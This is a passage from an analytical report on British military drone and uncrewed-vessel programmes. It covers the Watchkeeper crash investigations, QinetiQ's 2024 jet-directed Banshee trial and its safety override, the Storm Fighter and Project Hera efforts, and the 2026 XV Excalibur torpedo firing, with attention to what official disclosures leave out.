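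The controls were also confusing because two of the individual overrides were swapped, so the one labelled for altitude deviation suppressed warnings that the drone was too close to the ground. The official procedure for landing in low cloud included using this override, and investigators found that its use had come to seem normal.

The investigators judged that the crew had selected Master Override too early. The drone had plenty of fuel, so they could have kept it in the air while they sought advice or waited for the fog to clear. The captain reported feeling pressure to land before the crew's duty period ended, despite knowing that plenty of time remained, and was also aware that it would be dark within 90 minutes of the first attempt. The crew did not need to rush to meet their landing slot either, because no other aircraft was due and they could probably have extended it. The officer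 who had authorised the flight was in the control container but did not put on a headset, which limited how much he could discuss with the crew.

### Why testing had not prevented it

A similar fault had already destroyed WK031, when the lasers gave false readings over a wet runway and a gust caused the movement. In February 2015 the Military Aviation Authority issued safety advice about the landing software. The MOD's project team treated the fault as a problem with the drone's capability rather than its safety, according to the Defence Safety Authority (2016). The team expected any similar crash to happen on the runway, where it was unlikely to hurt anyone, and thought the same weather was unlikely to recur.

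Thales suggested several fixes, including a physical sensor on the wheels. The work then stalled because the project team was waiting for the WK031 investigation to finish and Thales was waiting for instructions from the team. WK006 crashed less than nine months after the safety advice. The MOD did not publish the *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* until August 2016.

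The weather in which Thales tested may also have mattered. From 2013 the company had restricted flying at West Wales when there was cloud at the connect point, but it did not tell the MOD's airworthiness authority or the Army crews at Boscombe Down. The restriction suggests that Thales knew of some difficulty, and it would have kept the company's test flights away from the conditions that exposed the fault. The Army's manual described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft.

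### WK042, where the crew could do much less

WK042's crew were looking for icy cloud over Cardigan Bay to test equipment that shakes ice off the wings with electric pulses. They flew the drone up to 8,800 feet without it detecting any, then turned it back because the wind had reached the permitted limit.

Watchkeeper calculated its airspeed from air pressure measured by two probes. The computer compared their readings, rejected any it judged wrong and averaged the rest. If it failed to reject a bad reading, the average would be wrong too. According to Cambrian News, investigators concluded that moisture in one of the probes had upset the automatic flight controls and led to a stall.

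The first caution, about a loss of backup in the velocity sensors, came at 10:39, and others followed during the descent. From 11:05 the drone made repeated manoeuvres intended to prevent a stall, pitching up and down about every 27 seconds. It accepted no commands from the ground during these manoeuvres, and any command the crew sent in between went to the same computer, which was still using the faulty airspeed. At 11:15 the commander declared an emergency, and the drone fell into the sea.

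The two accidents illustrate opposite problems with supervising automation. WK006's crew could switch off a safeguard without understanding what it protected against, and doing so contributed directly to the crash. On WK042, the safeguard was acting on bad data and the crew could not switch it off. The first caution came 36 minutes before the crash, so an earlier return might have saved WK042, but the crew would have had to recognise how serious the caution was.

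### Recommendations and repeated causes

The WK006 investigators identified three direct causes and 11 contributory factors. Their main recommendations were to:

- change the software so that it could not register a touchdown or start post-landing actions in the air
- look for every other situation in which a false touchdown might occur
- set limits for cloud and visibility, backed by thorough test evidence, and stop describing the drone as all-weather
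- make sure that supervisors were qualified on Watchkeeper, which the flying supervisor that day was not
- consider a deadline for replying to official safety advice

The main fault behind the WK031 crash clearly recurred in WK006, although a different movement triggered it. The head of the Defence Safety Authority noted that the investigators never understood the software well enough to say whether anything else could trigger the fault. The authority therefore told the investigators of both 2017 crashes to look for similarities with the first two, according to the terms of reference in its *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019).

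The airspeed fault on WK042 was technically different, but the lack of understanding persisted. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the authority, criticised Thales and the MOD for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works", Janes reported. He also thought they had used too little simulation and data and made the drone too complicated for its crews. His criticisms came more than four years after the first crash. The Army retired Watchkeeper in 2025, about 11 years after clearing it for service.

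### What the accident reports disclose

These reports explain much more about automation than the publicity for Unmanned Warrior did. The public knows only that one drone in that exercise failed to follow its lost-link procedure correctly. The WK006 report gives the rule that failed, the sensor readings that satisfied it and the timing to a twentieth of a second. Investigators also interviewed the crew and examined decisions that embarrassed the MOD and its contractor, which neither would have had much reason to publicise.

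The quality of the evidence depended partly on whether the aircraft was recovered. WK006 crashed on a runway, so investigators could download its flight computer. Two sea searches failed to find WK042 and only fragments washed ashore, so investigators had to rely on partial data recorded on the ground and mobile phone footage that ground staff had taken of their screens.

Commercial secrecy is another limit. The WK006 investigators could read Elbit's description of the landing software only under the supervision of Thales and U-TacS. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released its report on WK050 after a freedom of information request, but removed technical details to protect a contractor's commercial interests. It also removed passages that might have harmed relations with allies.

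An accident report is not meant to show how often a system works, but the flight numbers allow a rough estimate. WK031 crashed on flight 395 and WK042 on flight 593. If that numbering covers all the contractor-run flights from West Wales up to then, and no other aircraft were lost on them, about one flight in 300 ended in a crash. With only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere between one in 80 and one in 2,400.

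## Two later demonstrations: a jet-directed drone in 2024 and an armed uncrewed submarine in 2026

Almost all public information about the two later trials comes from the organisations that took part, often through news reports that repeat their statements. Neither trial led to a published accident investigation.

### The 2024 flight

On 25 April 2024 QinetiQ announced Britain's first flight in which a crewed aircraft teamed up with an autonomous jet drone. The company worked with Dstl, the Royal Navy and the RAF's warfare centre, under a research programme called Accelerating Air Autonomy Capability Experimentation. The announcement does not give the flight's date.

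The 2024 demonstration was a British first only for jets. In June 2020 QinetiQ had paired a crewed helicopter with a small multirotor drone on Salisbury Plain to look for targets, and it also claimed that trial as a British first, Scott (2020) reported for Janes. The operator was "on the loop", meaning that a person supervised the drone and could step in but did not have to steer it. Jets are harder to pair with drones because they cover far more ground and leave less time to correct a mistake.

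The drone was a modified Banshee Jet 80, a type that normally serves as a target for live firing practice. QinetiQ already operated Banshees under its contract to supply aerial targets. The crewed jet was a BAe 146, a type designed as a small airliner, which the company used as a flying testbed, according to Jennings (2024). The trial went as follows:

1. QinetiQ and Dstl spent a year on planning and development, including simulations and preparatory flights.
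2. The jet took off from Boscombe Down and headed for the Hebrides, where a team launched the Banshee from the range.
3. The jet took control of the drone, presumably from operators on the ground.
4. The jet sent the drone its orders.
5. The drone carried out its assignment automatically at 350 knots (about 650 kilometres an hour), in coordination with several simulated Banshees.

The orders used the message format of Link 16, the data network through which NATO aircraft and ships share positions and instructions. Link 16 combines standard messages with a jam-resistant radio system that carries them. QinetiQ's control technology, ACCSIOM, uses these messages and translates between long-range and short-range links so that drones can communicate with one another. A fighter that already handles Link 16 messages might therefore be able to direct a drone without major changes. But the announcement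 does not specify which radio carried the orders, so the flight may not have shown that the drone could work over Link 16's radio system.

It is also unclear how much the drone's software determined, because QinetiQ calls the drone autonomous but does not describe its mission. Under the definitions in JSP 936, the drone was autonomous if the order from the jet was to search an area and the software chose the route, but automated if the order only started a stored flight plan.

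The company also does not explain who in the jet gave the orders. A BAe 146 has room in the cabin for a dedicated operator, whereas the pilot of a single-seat fighter would have to direct the drone while flying. QinetiQ concluded that existing front-line combat aircraft might be able to work with next-generation drones. The trial used neither, so it is better evidence that the message format works than that a fighter pilot could manage the task.

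With simulated Banshees, the team could test a group while risking only one real aircraft, which is a sensible way to find faults in the coordination software. However, a simulated drone loses its radio link or drifts in the wind only if programmed to, and it cannot collide with anything. QinetiQ has not said how many simulated drones it used or what they had to coordinate.

### The safety override

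According to QinetiQ, built-in safety systems could override the drone's autonomous control to keep it inside a safe operating area. The company has not published the design, but in such systems the mission software usually controls where the drone flies, while a separate, much simpler program compares its position and course with a stored boundary. If the drone is about to cross the boundary, the simpler program takes over and turns it back or ends the flight.

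The override has to act early because a fast drone needs a lot of room to turn. The radius of a level turn is *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*), where *v* is the speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* the angle of bank. At 350 knots, or 180 metres per second, and an illustrative bank of 45 degrees, the radius is about 3.3 kilometres. A drone flying straight at the boundary would have to start turning at least that far away, and a two-second delay would add 360 metres. The Hebrides range has plenty of room for such a margin, but a small inland range might not.

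The arrangement makes the safety case much easier to write because, instead of proving that the mission software always chooses well, the team only has to prove that the simpler program will keep the drone inside the area. This protects people beyond the boundary from a bad plan, a software fault or a mistaken order from the jet. The Military Aviation Authority's later guidance on AI suggests a similar approach.

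Inside the boundary, though, the drone could still hit another aircraft or do its job badly. The override would not help much after an engine failure. It also depends on accurate position data. If the override and the mission software use the same faulty receiver, both will have the wrong position. The anti-stall safeguard on the Watchkeeper WK042 went wrong in a similar way, by acting on bad airspeed data.

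QinetiQ does not say whether the Banshee's override had its own source of position data. The range's tracking radar and termination equipment could provide some protection if it did not.

QinetiQ's announcement does not include how often the override intervened, which an outsider would need to know to judge the autonomy. If the override had to turn the drone back ten times, the flight was safe but the mission software was poor, while a flight with no interventions would reveal little about whether the override works.

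### QinetiQ's independence

QinetiQ supplied the autonomy, the crewed jet and the drone service, and it ran both sites. It therefore had a commercial interest in the result and controlled much of the evidence. Such an arrangement can mislead even if nobody falsifies anything, because a company can choose easy conditions, stop after a good run, or publish only the parts that went well.

Other organisations provided some checks. Dstl planned and developed the trial jointly with QinetiQ, and the Navy and the RAF's warfare centre took part. Peter Stockel, Dstl's chief for robotic and autonomous systems, said the work would make autonomy easier to integrate and "address regulatory requirements". QinetiQ's announcement does not name a regulator, but if the Banshee was on the military register, the company would have had to satisfy the Military Aviation Authority.

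This is a better answer on safety than on performance. An air safety regulator judges the risk to people, and a safe drone can still carry out its orders badly. Dstl had the expertise to judge how well the system worked, but had also helped to develop it. Stockel's published comments contain no measurements.

The MOD could reduce the problem without moving trials elsewhere. For example, a military squadron that had no part in the development could set the pass marks in advance, keep the raw data and publish a short summary. QinetiQ would still run the range, but it would no longer be the main source of information on whether its own product had worked.

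### Project Hera and Storm Fighter

QinetiQ and BAE Systems signed an agreement in September 2023 to work on flying crewed aircraft and drones together. Two years later they announced that they had tested controlling drones from a Typhoon, the RAF's main fighter, in a joint effort called Project Hera. The tests took place entirely in simulation, according to Jennings's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ test Eurofighter's control of UAVs*.

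The simulations covered some of what the 2024 flight had left unresolved, including the pilot's displays and controls. They also included a simulated Link 16 connection and "goal-based autonomy", in which the pilot sets an aim and the drone works out how to achieve it. Janes expected live trials in 2026, but BAE Systems said these depended on further discussions with the customer. Neither company appears to have announced a live Hera flight by early December 2026.

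On 16 July 2026 Luke Pollard, a defence minister, announced the name Storm Fighter for an uncrewed jet that would fly beside a crewed fighter, take direction from its pilot and eventually carry weapons. According to *The CCA Coronation Problem*, an opinion piece for sUAS News (Cagliarini, 2026), the programme has £300 million and is due to produce a demonstrator by 2030. The government hopes to fly one alongside a Typhoon as early as 2027 but has not committed to that date.

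Cagliarini argues that companies should have to prove they can build such an aircraft before the MOD pays for one. Britain's previous attempt, Project Mosquito, began with a £30 million contract in 2021, and the MOD cancelled it the following year, before anyone had built a prototype. The United States flew two competing designs before funding production. In July 2026 BAE Systems unveiled a concept for Storm Fighter and Boeing signalled interest, but the MOD had not yet published a formal competition. Cagliarini worried that ministers were already leaning towards BAE Systems based on a drawing.

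A British fly-off would make QinetiQ's position more awkward. The company is BAE Systems' partner in Project Hera, so if the contest were held on ranges it runs, Boeing could reasonably ask who would hold the data. The contest might be held elsewhere. Taranis, an earlier uncrewed combat jet that BAE Systems developed with funding from QinetiQ and others, first flew in 2013 at the Woomera range in Australia.

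### XV Excalibur before the firing

XV Excalibur (XV stands for "experimental vessel") is 12 metres long and displaces 19 tonnes. It is the largest uncrewed underwater vessel the Royal Navy has ever tried, according to the government's *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing*. The Plymouth company MSubs developed it from 2022 with the Submarine Delivery Agency, part of the MOD. When the Navy named the vessel in May 2025, it described Excalibur as a demonstrator that would shape future concepts but not "perform operational duties" (Royal Navy, 2025).

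In July 2025 operators in Australia controlled Excalibur while it was submerged in British waters, more than 10,000 miles away. The Royal Navy (2025) described this both as control and as a test of its ability to communicate with the vessel. "Control" could mean anything from sending a new destination every few hours to steering continuously. The signals probably passed through a mast, buoy or acoustic relay, but the Navy did not explain the method or the delay.

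The agency handed Excalibur over to the Navy that December, after acceptance trials in which, according to the MOD, it surpassed "several original design specifications". Barton gives no figures for these in *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy*. The Navy intended the project to build trust in autonomy and test military payloads, and it planned to continue sea trials until 2027. The torpedo firing therefore took place while the vessel itself was still undergoing trials.

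### The torpedo firing at BUTEC

*British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) reports that Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 torpedo at BUTEC on 13 September 2026. The Mk 48 is a heavyweight torpedo that submarines fire at ships and other submarines. The British government called the event a live firing, meaning that a real torpedo left the vessel, but the weapon was an inert exercise version.

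The firing was part of AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. A US Navy office for rapid projects approved the work in February 2026, seven months before the firing, according to *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026). The Royal Navy, an American undersea warfare centre and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also took part, along with companies that the US Navy did not name.

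Rafidiarimanda does not list QinetiQ as a participant. QinetiQ runs BUTEC, so its staff probably closed the area and tracked the torpedo, but the official statements quoted in the press do not describe what the range supplied.

The aim was to prove the connection between weapon and vessel, which had three parts:

- **Mechanical.** The vessel has to hold the torpedo securely and release it cleanly. A Mk 48 is nearly six metres long and weighs about 1.7 tonnes, so Excalibur also has to stay stable when a load half its own length suddenly leaves.
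- **Electrical.** The torpedo needs power and a data connection until the moment of launch.
- **Software.** The vessel's computer has to send settings and a launch command that the American weapon accepts, and read back whether the weapon is ready.

Excalibur carried a "specialist management system" to fire and control the torpedo, according to Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements*. Shephard identifies the torpedo as a Mod 4, while Rafidiarimanda, following the website Navy Lookout, identifies it as the much newer Mod 7. The two versions have different electronics, so a connection that works with one may need changes for the other.

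The test involved only one type of vessel and one type of weapon, though Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, said it "validates our shared vision for true interchangeability". The next phase, Project Cutlass, will use a different vessel, the Dive-XL made by the American company Anduril, so engineers will have to work out at least some of the mechanical connection again.

Cutlass will also address tactics and command and control, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). Those questions probably played little part in the September firing. The official statements contain no claim that Excalibur found a target, identified it or judged whether to attack, and they do not give the distance the torpedo ran. One launch is also far fewer than the 59 straight successes needed to show a failure rate below 5%.

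The claim to a first is also narrow. Britain and the United States said that neither had previously launched a heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel. As Rafidiarimanda points out, Ukraine had already used armed underwater drones against the Russian fleet in the Black Sea.

None of these accounts identifies who gave the order to fire. Someone ashore or on a nearby ship may have sent the command at the moment of launch, which would have required a working link to Excalibur. Or someone may have approved a stored plan that launched the torpedo at a set time and place. This would have worked without a link, but nobody could have called off the launch if a fishing boat had strayed into the area. The software is less likely to have chosen the moment itself, since the trial tested whether the weapon and the vessel could work together at all.

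### What the two announcements disclose

| | Jet-directed drone, 2024 | Excalibur, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | One mission, after an unstated number of preparatory flights | One launch during a three-week experiment |
| Failures | None reported | None reported |
| Interference with radio or other links | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Human control | Orders came from the crewed jet, and a safety system could override the drone | Not explained |
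| Performance figures | Speed only | None |

QinetiQ's announcement gives more detail about control, but omits who gave the orders and what they were. The official statements about Excalibur are more precise about what the engineers were trying to prove. Neither gives enough information to estimate how often either system would work.

The lack of information about interference matters particularly for the drone, because an enemy would try to jam its link to the jet, and copying Link 16's message format provides none of the protection of Link 16's radio. Excalibur would be easier to find if it surfaced or raised a mast to ask for permission to fire. If it stayed deep, its commanders might have to let it act on orders that were hours old.

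Secrecy could explain some of the gaps, since figures on resistance to jamming, or on the depth and speed at which Excalibur can launch, would help an adversary. The number of attempts made and abandoned would probably be less useful to one. A freedom of information request revealed the ditched drones and the lost-link fault at Unmanned Warrior, so the absence of reported failures in 2024 and 2026 is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong.
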